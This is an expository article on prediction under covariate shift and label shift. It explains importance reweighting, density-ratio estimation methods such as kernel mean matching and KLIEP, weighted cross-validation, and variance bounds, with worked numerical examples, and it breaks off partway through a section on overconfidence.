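# Prediction under covariate shift and label shift: importance reweighting, worst-case methods and their guarantees

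## The problem: training and test data that differ in their inputs or their labels

Covariate shift and label shift are two ways in which the data a predictive model is used on can differ from the data it was trained on. Both terms come from supervised learning, in which an analyst collects examples, each pairing an input x (a patient's measurements, an image) with a label y (sick or healthy, the digit in the image), and fits a function that predicts y from x. Textbook methods assume that later inputs come from the same distribution as the examples, but often they don't. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) gives an example from heart-disease records at hospitals in Budapest and in Long Beach, California. A linear classifier fitted to the age and cholesterol of the Budapest patients is a poor fit for the Long Beach patients because the two groups differ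 in age.

The labelled examples come from the source distribution, p, and the cases on which people will use the model come from the target distribution, q. The analyst has n labelled pairs from p, here measurements and diagnoses from Budapest, and m unlabelled inputs from q, here measurements without diagnoses from Long Beach. Only errors on q count, so high accuracy in Budapest does not make up for low accuracy in Long Beach.

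### Why the task needs an assumption

If nothing links p and q, the task is impossible, however much data the analyst has. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, shows why with an example. Suppose the target photographs of cats and dogs look exactly like the source photographs, so that q(x) = p(x), but every label has flipped between cat and dog. An analyst with only unlabelled target photographs cannot tell this case from one in which nothing changed, and any predictor that is right in one case is wrong in the other. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, point out that the two distributions also may not overlap, in which case the labelled data carry no information about part of the target. Kouw and Loog conclude that an analyst always has to assume some condition, so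 every adaptive classifier fails in some setting.

The useful assumptions hold part of the distribution fixed. The joint distribution of inputs and labels splits in two ways,

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y),

and each kind of shift changes the first factor of one split while leaving the second alone.

Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs changes, q(x) ≠ p(x), but the probability of each label given the input stays the same, q(y|x) = p(y|x). ("Covariates" is the statistical term for inputs.) Amos Storkey's opening chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of predicting lung cancer five years ahead from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily but not the risk for a person with given habits.

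Under **label shift**, the class proportions change, so q(y) ≠ p(y), but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so q(x|y) = p(x|y). Storkey's example is spam filtering, where the share of spam can rise while spam and ordinary messages each look the same as before. Older work calls label shift prior probability shift or target shift.

The names are a little misleading, because the class proportions and the mix of inputs can both change under either kind of shift. A smoking ban, for example, is a covariate shift, but it presumably also lowers the cancer rate. Observing a change in the inputs or the class proportions therefore does not show which assumption holds.

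Many real cases are neither pure covariate shift nor pure label shift. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from sick patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it used university students as healthy controls. The textbook calls the result extreme covariate shift and says that conventional methods probably could not have corrected it. Strictly, both p(x|y) and p(y|x) seem to change. Students and healthy older men have different blood, so p(x|y) changes for the healthy class. In the training data, an older man's blood profile nearly always came with the label "sick", which will not be true in a clinic, so p(y|x) changes too.

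Two ratios recur throughout. The importance weight, w, is the target probability divided by the source probability: w(x) = q(x)/p(x) for inputs and w(y) = q(y)/p(y) for classes. An input three times as common in the target as in the source has weight 3. The inverse ratio, r(x) = p(x)/q(x), is the same quantity upside down, and it gets its own letter because one family of worst-case methods uses it directly. Where the target has inputs that never occur in the source, w(x) is infinite while r(x) is simply zero. Classes raise the same difficulty. As Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, remark, without prior knowledge there is no way to reason about a target class that the source lacks. (The letters are not standard: Dive into Deep Learning uses q for the source and p for the target.)

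### Which way the causes run

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) bases the choice between the two assumptions on which variable is the cause and which is the effect. It starts from the principle that the mechanism turning a cause into an effect does not depend on how often each cause occurs. If the frequency of the causes changes, there is therefore no reason to expect p(effect|cause) to change with it.

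If the input causes the label, p(y|x) describes the mechanism that produces the label. This mechanism stays the same when p(x) changes, so covariate shift is the natural assumption. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of predicting splicing patterns (how a cell cuts and rejoins genetic messages) from genomic sequences, where one may assume that the basic machinery is stable across species even though the sequences differ.

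Suppose instead that the label causes the input, as when a person's intention to write a 7 produces an image of one. Then p(x|y) describes the mechanism, and label shift is the natural assumption. A classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of the cause given the effect. This probability depends on both the mechanism and the frequency of the causes, so it changes when the frequencies change. Medical diagnosis has the same structure, since diseases cause symptoms.

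The direction also affects how useful unlabelled inputs are. In the causal direction, p(x) contains no information about p(y|x), so more inputs do not improve an estimate of p(y|x). *On Causality in Domain Adaptation and Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) similarly finds that, for parametric models, unlabelled target data do not help in causal learning but do help in anticausal learning under certain conditions. Schölkopf and colleagues caution that even when p(y|x) is the same in both distributions, the best prediction rule to fit may differ between them, because fitting to finite data can favour simple functions that do well where source inputs are dense and badly where target inputs are dense.

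These considerations suggest which assumption is plausible, but they don't establish that it holds. Hidden common causes or unusual sampling can make either assumption false.

### A disease that becomes fifty times as common

Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia classifier that a clinic trains in August, on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients, and the clinic needs to know the true rate and whether it can still trust the classifier. In a version simple enough to work by hand, the true prevalence rises from 0.1% to 5%, and the only input is a symptom that is ten times as likely in the sick as in the healthy, say 50% against 5%.

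Among 100,000 patients from the source, 100 are sick, of whom 50 have the symptom, and 99,900 are healthy, of whom 4,995 have it. The probability of disease given the symptom is therefore 50/5,045, or about 1%. Among 100,000 patients from the target, 5,000 are sick, of whom 2,500 have the symptom, and 95,000 are healthy, of whom 4,750 have it. The probability is now 2,500/7,250, or about 34%. In both populations, 50% of sick patients and 5% of healthy patients have the symptom, but the probability of disease given the symptom, p(y|x), is about 35 times as high in the target.

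An analyst without target labels would see only that the share of patients with the symptom had risen from 5.0% to 7.25%, and could not tell from the unlabelled data whether to assume covariate shift or label shift. Someone who assumed covariate shift would keep the old probabilities of disease (about 1% with the symptom and 0.05% without) and conclude that roughly 0.12% of patients are sick, which is too low by a factor of about forty. Someone who assumed label shift would get the correct figure of 5% from the same data.

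When the new class proportions are known, correcting the old probabilities takes only Bayes' rule. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out the derivation. Write the within-class distribution of inputs in both worlds:

p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y)  and  q(x|y) = q(y|x) q(x) / q(y).

Label shift makes the two left-hand sides equal. Equating the right-hand sides and solving for q(y|x) gives

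q(y|x) = p(y|x) · [q(y)/p(y)] · [p(x)/q(x)].

The last factor is the same for every label, so it only rescales the answer. Hence

**q(y|x) ∝ w(y) p(y|x)**,

and dividing by the sum of w(y) p(y|x) over all the classes makes the probabilities add to one. In the example, w is 0.05/0.001 = 50 for the sick and 0.95/0.999 ≈ 0.95 for the healthy. Multiplying the old probabilities of 0.0099 and 0.9901 by these weights gives 0.496 and 0.942, and 0.496/(0.496 + 0.942) is again 34%.

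The correction needs no retraining. Saerens and colleagues tried it on an artificial problem with two classes and twenty features, training a neural network on equal numbers from each class and testing it on samples with other proportions. When the first class made up 10% of the test sample, correcting with the true proportions raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%; at 90% it raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.0%. At 60% it made no difference. The gains are modest partly because the correction affects accuracy only in cases where it changes the most probable label. In the disease example it changes no labels, since 34% is still under a half, though a doctor would surely act differently on 34% than on 1%. In practice the new proportions are unknown, and estimating w(y) from a classifier's errors is a separate problem.

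Covariate shift and label shift can both hold when the input determines the label with certainty. Every p(y|x) is then 0 or 1, and multiplying by w(y) and rescaling leaves it unchanged, so covariate shift holds even if the labels cause the inputs. Clear photographs of familiar objects come close to this. Dive into Deep Learning advises that label shift methods are often the better choice in such cases, because they work with a short list of classes instead of modeling high-dimensional inputs.

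### Fitting, scoring, worst cases and kernels

Empirical risk minimisation is the standard way to fit a predictor. The risk of a predictor f is its expected loss, E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where ℓ scores a prediction against the true label. The analyst can't compute this expectation without knowing the distribution, so they minimise the average loss on the training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). As n grows, the average for any fixed predictor approaches its risk under the training distribution p. But the analyst wants low risk under the test distribution q, and a predictor's risk can differ between the two.

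The usual score for probabilistic predictions is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the true label. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A predictor that spreads its probability evenly over k classes always has a loss of log₂ k bits, which is 1 bit for two classes and about 3.32 for ten. A predictor that does worse than this is worse than having no model, and this happens easily under shift. Among target patients with the symptom, the average loss is about 2.3 bits for the old prediction of 1%, 1 bit for the even guess, and 0.93 bits for the corrected prediction of 34%. Log loss is large when a predictor is confident and wrong, and infinite when it gives the true label a probability of zero.

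A minimax predictor treats the choice as a game. The analyst picks a predictor, an adversary then picks the worst distribution from an allowed set, and the analyst wants the smallest loss that survives this:

min over f, max over Q in the allowed set, of E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)].

The best worst-case prediction depends on the set of label distributions the adversary may choose from. If the adversary may pick any of k labels and the score is log loss, the analyst should give each label probability 1/k, because the adversary could pick any label given less and cause a larger loss. The worst-case loss is then exactly log₂ k. Smaller sets permit more confident predictions. Saerens and colleagues mention an old version in which the adversary controls only the class proportions, and the analyst plans for the least favourable proportions instead of estimating the real ones. In robust bias-aware prediction,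 the adversary picks the label probabilities for each input, but its choices must match statistics of the source data.

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ. K(x, x′) is the inner product of two feature vectors φ(x) and φ(x′), which may be infinitely long, but one can compute with K without writing them down. Each kernel has a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which consists of weighted sums f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x) and their limits. The squared norm of such a sum, Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ), is small for smooth functions and large for wiggly ones, so penalising the norm while fitting lets an analyst use a very rich space without just memorising the data.

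There are three main approaches to the problem. The first multiplies each training example's loss by its importance weight, so that the weighted source sample resembles the target. The second chooses the predictor with the smallest loss in the worst case that the source data allow. The third leaves the training data unweighted and relies on a model flexible enough to get p(y|x) right for any input.

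## The case for reweighting the training data

Reweighting lets an analyst estimate the loss on the target from source labels alone. It comes from importance sampling, a statistical technique for averaging over one distribution while sampling from another. Take the expected target loss of any predictor f, use covariate shift to replace q(y|x) with p(y|x), then multiply and divide by p(x):

E_q[ℓ(f(x), y)] = Σ_y ∫ ℓ(f(x), y) q(x) p(y|x) dx

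= Σ_y ∫ [q(x)/p(x)] ℓ(f(x), y) p(x) p(y|x) dx

= **E_p[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)]**.

The first line is what the analyst wants to know but cannot observe. The last line is an average over the source, which the analyst can estimate from the n labelled examples as (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). This estimate is unbiased for any fixed predictor, and the derivation does not depend on the choice of loss or the form of f.

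Dividing by p(x) requires that p(x) > 0 wherever q(x) > 0. From this support condition, Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift*, conclude that an analyst can compensate for covariate shift only if the source covers everything that occurs in the target. Suppose a tenth of the target patients are over 80 and the source has no such patients. The weighted average then leaves out whatever those patients contribute to the loss, and a larger source sample does not help. Source inputs that never occur in the target are harmless, because they get a weight of zero.

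The same steps work under label shift, with w(y) in place of w(x). Kouw and Loog write the identity with the joint ratio q(x, y)/p(x, y) as the weight. This version holds for any kind of shift, given the support condition, but nobody can compute the joint ratio without target labels. Assuming covariate shift or label shift reduces it to a ratio that can be estimated using unlabelled inputs.

### A model that is too simple for both groups

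Suppose there are two groups of inputs, A and B, with mean outcomes of 0 and 1. Group A makes up 80% of the source and 20% of the target, and group B makes up the rest. The model must predict the same constant c for everyone, and the loss is the squared difference between c and the group's mean outcome.

Unweighted training minimises 0.8c² + 0.2(1 − c)², which gives c = 0.2. The source error is then 0.16, but the target error is 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.52.

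The importance weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for group A and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for group B. Among 100 source examples, the 80 from group A now count as 20 and the 20 from group B count as 80, which matches the target's proportions. Weighted training minimises 0.2c² + 0.8(1 − c)², so it predicts 0.8, and the target error falls to 0.16, the lowest any constant can achieve. The source error rises to 0.52, but this doesn't matter if nobody will use the model on the source.

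Weighting helps here because the model can't fit both groups, and the weights determine which group's errors count more. A model with a separate prediction for each group would predict 0 and 1 whatever the weights were.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, gave the general argument for fitting a parametric model by maximising a weighted log-likelihood, which is the same as minimising weighted log loss. By the identity, the weighted average loss of each parameter value approaches its expected target loss as n grows. Under the usual regularity conditions, the fitted parameter therefore approaches the value with the lowest target loss, whereas the unweighted fit approaches the value with the lowest source loss. If the model is misspecified, meaning that no parameter value gives the true relation between input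 and label, these two values generally differ, and more source data will not remove the difference.

Shimodaira judged weight functions by the expected Kullback–Leibler loss, the average amount by which the log loss of the fitted probabilities exceeds that of the true ones. He showed that the asymptotically best weight function is q(x)/p(x) for a misspecified model and uniform for a well-specified one. For moderate sample sizes the best weights fall in between, and he chose them by minimising a variant of an information criterion, which estimates the expected loss from the training data.

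How much this argument matters depends on how often models are misspecified. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, hold that in practice every model is misspecified to some extent. If they are right, an analyst with enough data should prefer the weighted fit, which approaches the best available predictor for the target. They also warn that fully weighted estimates can be unstable in small samples.

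Ignoring the weights can cause large errors even in a problem that looks mild. In an example from Shimodaira, which *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (Huang, Smola and colleagues) later reran, the outcome is y = −x + x³ plus noise, and the model is a straight line. Source inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and target inputs follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. With unlimited data, the unweighted fit approaches the line 0.5x − 0.25, while the best line for the target is −0.73x. The unweighted line slopes the wrong way because the source contains many inputs above 0.6, where the curve turns upwards. Its mean squared error on the target, excluding noise, is about 0.20, compared with 0.004 for the best line. The example also favours reweighting, since the source covers the target well and no weight exceeds 3.7.

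### Estimating the weights from unlabelled inputs

Sometimes the analyst knows the weights, at least up to a constant. Bickel and colleagues give the example of credit scoring, where a bank has repayment records only for customers it lent to, while new applicants resemble everyone who ever applied. If the bank's decision depended only on x, p(x) is proportional to q(x) times the probability of selection given x, so the right weight is one divided by that probability. A borrower of a type the bank accepted one time in ten counts ten times as much as one of a type it always accepted. If the bank never accepted a type, the support condition fails.

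Usually the analyst has only the two sets of inputs, and the standard methods use them to estimate the ratio q(x)/p(x) directly. They avoid estimating p(x) and q(x) separately and dividing, because densities are hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions and, as Huang and colleagues point out, a small error in p(x) where it is close to zero produces a huge error in the weight.

**Kernel mean matching.** Huang and colleagues choose weights that make the source sample look like the target sample in the feature space of a kernel. Let φ(x) be the feature vector of x, and write x′ for target inputs. The procedure finds source weights β₁, …, βₙ that minimise the squared distance between two averages:

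‖(1/n) Σᵢ βᵢ φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ φ(x′ⱼ)‖².

In the two-group example, let φ be (1, 0) for group A and (0, 1) for group B. The target average is (0.2, 0.8) and the weighted source average is (0.8β_A, 0.2β_B), so the distance is zero exactly when β_A = 0.25 and β_B = 4. In general, matching a few averages does not determine the ratio. Huang and colleagues prove that matching averages does determine it if the analyst knows the two distributions exactly and the kernel is universal, meaning that its functions can approximate any continuous function. The Gaussian kernel is universal.

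With finite samples, multiplying out the squared distance leaves a quadratic program:

minimise ½ βᵀKβ − κᵀβ, subject to 0 ≤ βᵢ ≤ B and |Σᵢ βᵢ − n| ≤ nε.

Here K is the matrix of similarities between source inputs, and κᵢ = (n/m) Σⱼ K(xᵢ, x′ⱼ) measures how close source input i is to the target inputs. The term κᵀβ favours large weights on source inputs near many target inputs. The term βᵀKβ discourages large weights on source inputs that lie close together, since a dense cluster needs less weight per example. The bound B stops any one example from dominating, and ε keeps the average weight near 1. Huang and colleagues recommend an ε of order B/√n. In their experiments they set B = 1000 and ε = (√n − 1)/√n. This ε is loose, so with 100 examples the average weight may be anything from 0.1 to 1.9.

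The experiments drew biased training samples from standard datasets. Kernel mean matching beat unweighted training in all 23 experiments, though sometimes by less than the margin of error, and was the most accurate of three methods in 13. On one dataset of computer activity, the normalised squared error was 10 without weights, 4.0 with weights from the true selection probabilities and 1.9 with kernel mean matching. Predicting the test set's average outcome for every case would score 1, so even the best of these models was poor. The estimated weights also beat the true ones over 100 trials of the straight-line example, so the exact ratio does not necessarily give the best weights for a finite sample.

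**Direct fitting of the ratio.** Kernel mean matching gives weights only at the source inputs, which makes it hard to check a choice of kernel width on held-out data. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, instead fit a function ŵ(x) that has a value everywhere. Their method is KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure. The function is a sum of Gaussian kernels of width σ with non-negative coefficients,

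ŵ(x) = Σₗ αₗ K(x, cₗ),

with up to 100 centres cₗ that they pick at random from the target inputs, because the weights are large where the target is dense and the source is sparse.

If ŵ were correct, ŵ(x)p(x) would equal q(x). KLIEP therefore minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q(x) to ŵ(x)p(x), which is

E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))] − E_q[log ŵ(x)].

The first term doesn't depend on ŵ, so the analyst only has to maximise the average of log ŵ over the target inputs. The average of ŵ over the source inputs must be 1, since ŵ(x)p(x) has to be a probability distribution. Without this constraint, the analyst could increase the objective without limit by scaling up ŵ. The problem is convex, so gradient ascent finds the global optimum. To choose the width σ without using labelled data, the analyst holds out some target inputs, fits ŵ on the others, and keeps the width with the highest average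 log ŵ on the held-out inputs.

Least-squares fitting replaces the divergence with the squared error ½E_p[(ŵ(x) − w(x))²]. The true w seems to be needed, but when one multiplies out the square, it appears only in a constant and in the cross term E_p[w(x)ŵ(x)]. By the reweighting identity, that cross term equals E_q[ŵ(x)]. What remains to minimise is

½E_p[ŵ(x)²] − E_q[ŵ(x)],

and the analyst can estimate both parts from unlabelled inputs. If ŵ is a weighted sum of fixed functions and the analyst adds a squared penalty on the coefficients, the answer is the solution of a single system of linear equations. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, developed this version. They also derived a formula for its leave-one-out error, so tuning it is cheap too.

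**A classifier that separates source from target.** The analyst can also pool the n source inputs and m target inputs, label each with the sample it came from, and train a classifier to tell them apart. Bayes' rule turns its probabilities into weights. Since p(x) is the distribution of x among pooled inputs with the label "source", it equals P(source|x)P(x)/P(source), and q(x) has the same form with "target". Dividing one by the other cancels P(x):

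w(x) = [P(source)/P(target)] · [P(target|x)/P(source|x)].

The first factor, n/m, corrects for the sizes of the two samples. In the two-group example with 100 source and 200 target inputs, group B has 20 source and 160 target members, so the odds that a member of group B comes from the target sample are 8 to 1. Multiplying 8 by n/m = 100/200 gives the correct weight of 4.

Bickel and colleagues stress that this means estimating the probability of one binary variable instead of two distributions over high-dimensional inputs. If the classifier is a logistic regression, with P(source|x) = 1/(1 + exp(−vᵀx)), the weight is (n/m) exp(−vᵀx). Any classifier will do if its probabilities are accurate, but correctly identifying which sample is more likely is not enough. Bickel and colleagues also fit this classifier and the final predictor in a single optimisation, arguing that fitting one after the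 other generally misses the best joint solution.

Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues compared most of these methods on nine benchmark datasets, each with 100 labelled source examples and 500 target inputs. They scaled the results so that unweighted training had an average error of 1.00. On this scale, KLIEP's average error was 0.94. Kernel mean matching ranged from 0.98 to 1.20 across the three kernel widths they reported. A logistic regression classifier had an error of 1.06, and separate density estimates had 1.07. KLIEP's inventors ran this comparison, and its 6% improvement is small compared with the spread of about a third between repetitions. The results do support choosing the kernel width with held-out data, since the worst width raised the error by more than KLIEP reduced it.

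### Cross-validation with weights

Analysts also need to choose between models, usually by cross-validation, which means training on part of the labelled data and measuring the loss on the rest. Under covariate shift this estimates the source loss, so it can lead an analyst to choose the wrong model. In the two-group example, the analyst would choose a prediction of 0.2 over one of 0.8.

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller fix this by weighting the held-out losses. If f₋ⱼ is the predictor trained without example j, the leave-one-out version of their score is

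(1/n) Σⱼ w(xⱼ) ℓ(f₋ⱼ(xⱼ), yⱼ).

f₋ⱼ is trained without example j, so the reweighting identity applies to it as to any fixed predictor. The expected value of each term is therefore the expected target loss of a predictor trained on n − 1 examples, which is nearly the quantity the analyst wants. The proof assumes the weights are known, but it holds for any loss, any model and any training method, including one that ignores the weights. An analyst who doubts that weighted training helps can therefore use weighted cross-validation to compare it with unweighted training.

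One common use is choosing how strongly to weight the training examples. Raising each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1 gives unweighted training at λ = 0 and full weighting at λ = 1. In the two-group example, λ = 0.5 gives weights of 0.5 and 2, a prediction of 0.5 and a target error of 0.25. This is worse than full weighting with unlimited data, but with little data, the smaller spread of the weights can reduce variance enough to make up for it.

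Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller tested ways of choosing λ on a regression problem in which a straight line had to fit a curve. The 150 source inputs were centred on 1 and the target inputs on 2, so the model had to extrapolate. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average target error was 0.356 with λ chosen by ordinary cross-validation, 0.077 with weighted cross-validation, and 0.069 when they used the target labels to pick the best λ each time. They used the true densities for these figures, but report that estimating the densities made the errors only slightly larger. Densities are easy to estimate for one-dimensional inputs like these, so this result is weak evidence that estimated densities would work as well for images.

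Weighted cross-validation cannot be used to choose between methods of estimating the weights, because its scores depend on those weights. KLIEP therefore has a separate check that uses only target inputs.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use and build on these methods. In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) cite KLIEP as a standard way to estimate the ratio, and say that analysts commonly choose λ with weighted cross-validation or an information criterion like Shimodaira's. Instead of choosing one λ, their method fits a linear model by weighted least squares for each of a range of values and averages the fitted models, with shares calculated from the data. They prove that when the linear model is misspecified, the average does asymptotically as well on the target as the best possible average of the same fits. When the model is well specified,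 and with a suitable penalty, the shares concentrate on fits with little or no weighting. An analyst therefore doesn't need to know in advance whether the model is well specified, though the proofs assume bounded weights and a sufficiently accurate estimate of the ratio.

Kernel mean matching is also in use, in a modified form. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, call importance weighting "widely adopted" and deal with ratios that have no upper limit. Such a ratio can't belong to the kernel spaces they use, because every function in those spaces is bounded. They therefore estimate the ratio of the target to a mixture of source and target,

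φ(x) = q(x) / [(1 − α)p(x) + αq(x)],

which never exceeds 1/α, by a procedure that they interpret as kernel mean matching. (This φ is a ratio, not a feature vector.) They cap the estimate and convert it back with w = (1 − α)φ/(1 − αφ). With α = 0.5, an input of weight 4 has a mixture ratio of 1.6, and the formula returns 4.

There is less evidence of current use for least-squares fitting and the source-against-target classifier. Zhang and colleagues cite both among the established ways to estimate the ratio, but give KLIEP as their example. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) also includes least-squares fitting in its short list of ratio estimators, alongside kernel mean matching and KLIEP. These are methods papers, so they show what researchers use, not what hospitals or companies run.

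## Why reweighting can have high variance and weak guarantees

The weighted average loss is right on average over many source samples, but an analyst has only one sample, and its error depends on the variance. Take a fixed predictor, and write ℓ for its loss on a random example and R for its expected target loss. The n terms w(xᵢ)ℓᵢ are independent with mean R, so

Var[(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)ℓᵢ] = (E_p[w²ℓ²] − R²)/n.

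With n labelled examples from the target, the variance would be (E_q[ℓ²] − R²)/n. The reweighting identity gives E_p[w²ℓ²] = E_q[wℓ²], so the variance under reweighting differs only by a factor of w inside the target average. Reweighting has high variance when the predictor has sizeable losses on inputs with large weights. If its losses fall mostly on inputs with weights below 1, the variance can be lower than with target data.

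The effective sample size turns this into a rule of thumb. Suppose that losses have the same variance σ² whatever the weight. The weighted average Σwᵢℓᵢ/Σwᵢ then has variance σ²Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)², while an ordinary average of k losses has variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives

**k = (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ² ≈ n/E_p[w²]**,

where the approximation holds because the average weight is close to 1 in a large sample. In the two-group example, where 80 of 100 source examples have weight 0.25 and 20 have weight 4, the mean squared weight is 3.25, so the 100 examples are worth about 31.

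Papers describe this quantity in two ways. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, require a finite mean squared weight under the source. Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, require a finite mean weight under the target. These are the same condition, because

E_p[w²] = ∫ p(x) [q(x)/p(x)]² dx = ∫ q(x) [q(x)/p(x)] dx = E_q[w].

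### Shifted and widened Gaussians

Let the source be N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the target be N(μ, 1). Dividing the densities gives w(x) = exp(μx − μ²/2). For a standard normal x, E[exp(tx)] = exp(t²/2), so

E_p[w²] = E_p[exp(2μx − μ²)] = exp(2μ² − μ²) = **exp(μ²)**.

A thousand source examples are therefore worth about 368 target examples at μ = 1, 18 at μ = 2 and less than one at μ = 3. When several independent inputs shift, their mean squared weights multiply. If one input shifts by half a standard deviation, the thousand examples are worth about 779 target examples. If 20 inputs each shift by that much, the mean squared weight is exp(5) ≈ 148, and the thousand examples are worth about 7.

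The largest weight is a poor guide to how much variance reweighting adds. Shalizi (2012), in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, considers a shift of only μ = 0.05. The weight w(x) grows without limit as x increases, yet a thousand examples still have an effective sample size of about 997, because the very large weights belong to inputs that almost never occur in either distribution.

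A difference in spread can do more harm. If the target is N(0, s²), the same kind of calculation gives

E_p[w²] = **1/(s√(2 − s²))** for s² < 2,

and infinity for s² ≥ 2. A target narrower than the source is fairly safe, since no weight exceeds 1/s. With a wider target, a thousand examples are worth 898 at s = 1.2 and 280 at s = 1.4, and at s = √2 ≈ 1.414 the variance becomes infinite. The weighted average still converges to the right value, but its typical error no longer shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

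Cortes and colleagues work through a more extreme case, s = 10, in which a few outlying source examples dominate all the others even though the source sits in the middle of the target. This happens because the furthest of n source examples lies at about √(2 log n), and its weight is of order n^0.99. For n = 1,000 that distance is about 3.7, and 71% of the target lies further out.

They also tested the condition in two dimensions. The source and target were different mixtures of two Gaussians, the label was positive inside a circle, and the classifier was a straight line touching that circle. In this setup, the mean squared weight is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 times the target's. With a ratio of 0.75, just above that threshold, weighted training quickly found a good line. When the ratio was 0.3, the average error over 40 runs was still close to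 50% with 5,000 examples.

### Bounds for bounded and unbounded weights

Cortes and colleagues turned these observations into guarantees. They assume that the analyst knows the weights exactly and that the loss lies between 0 and 1. Suppose first that no weight exceeds M and that the analyst chooses from a finite set H of predictors. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor f in H satisfies

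R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2M(log|H| + log(1/δ))/(3n) + √(2E_p[w²](log|H| + log(1/δ))/n).

R(f) is the expected target loss and R̂(f) is the weighted average loss on the source sample. The log|H| terms account for choosing among many predictors, one of which may look good by luck. The term with M allows for a single example having a very large weight, and it shrinks like 1/n. The square-root term accounts for the variance and shrinks only like 1/√n, so it dominates in large samples.

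A simpler argument, from Hoeffding's inequality, gives a margin of M√(log(2/δ)/2n) for one predictor, which is much larger than the finer bound's margin when large weights are rare. Suppose a group makes up 0.01% of the source and 1% of the target, so its weight is M = 100, while the mean squared weight is only about 2. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the finer bound gives a margin of 0.054, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 1.36, which is useless for a loss that can't exceed 1.

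The mean squared weight is not just a by-product of the proof. Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If H contains a predictor that is always wrong, and M² is not too large compared with n times the variance of the weights, then with some fixed probability the weighted estimate for at least one predictor is off by √((E_p[w²] − 1)/4n) or more. (The probability they can guarantee is well under 1%.)

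The bounded-weight result does not cover even two Gaussians that differ by 0.05. For unbounded weights with a finite mean square, Cortes and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2^(5/4) √E_p[w²] · [(D log(2en/D) + log(4/δ))/n]^(3/8).

D, which replaces log|H|, is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how flexible an infinite set of predictors is. The largest weight no longer appears, but the margin shrinks like n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2), ignoring logarithms, so halving it takes about 6.3 times as many examples instead of 4 times.

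In practice this guarantee is weak. For D = 3, μ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the margin with 1,000 examples is about 1.01, which is again too large to be informative. Reducing it to 0.1 takes more than 800,000 examples. Real errors may be much smaller than the bound. The rate is slow partly because, as Shalizi explains, the proof replaces an awkward logarithmic expression with a simple power, which produces the exponent 3/8. Cortes and colleagues also have a version with a faster rate, but it is harder to read. *Relative deviation learning bounds and generalization with unbounded loss functions* (Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri, 2019) later gave detailed proofs of this type of bound.

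Heavy tails also mean that high confidence requires a much wider margin of error. Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025) point out that heavy tails rule out anything stricter than polynomial bounds such as Chebyshev's inequality, in which the margin grows like 1/√δ, where δ is the chance that the bound fails. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.05% then makes the margin ten times as wide, compared with about 1.6 times when it grows like √log(1/δ). The bound for unbounded weights contains the milder log(4/δ) because it only limits how far the true loss can exceed the estimate, and rare huge weights mainly make the estimate too high.

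### Why heavy examples make classifiers overconfident

Weighted training adds a problem beyond estimating the loss, because it chooses the predictor with the smallest estimated loss. Liu and Ziebart observe that a few heavily weighted examples often dominate the weighted loss, and that fitting mainly those examples leads to overconfident predictions for the target.

In the Gaussian case with μ = 2, half of the target distribution lies above x = 2, but only about 23 of 1,000 source examples do, so those 23 carry about half the total weight. The roughly four examples above x = 2.67 carry about a quarter of it.

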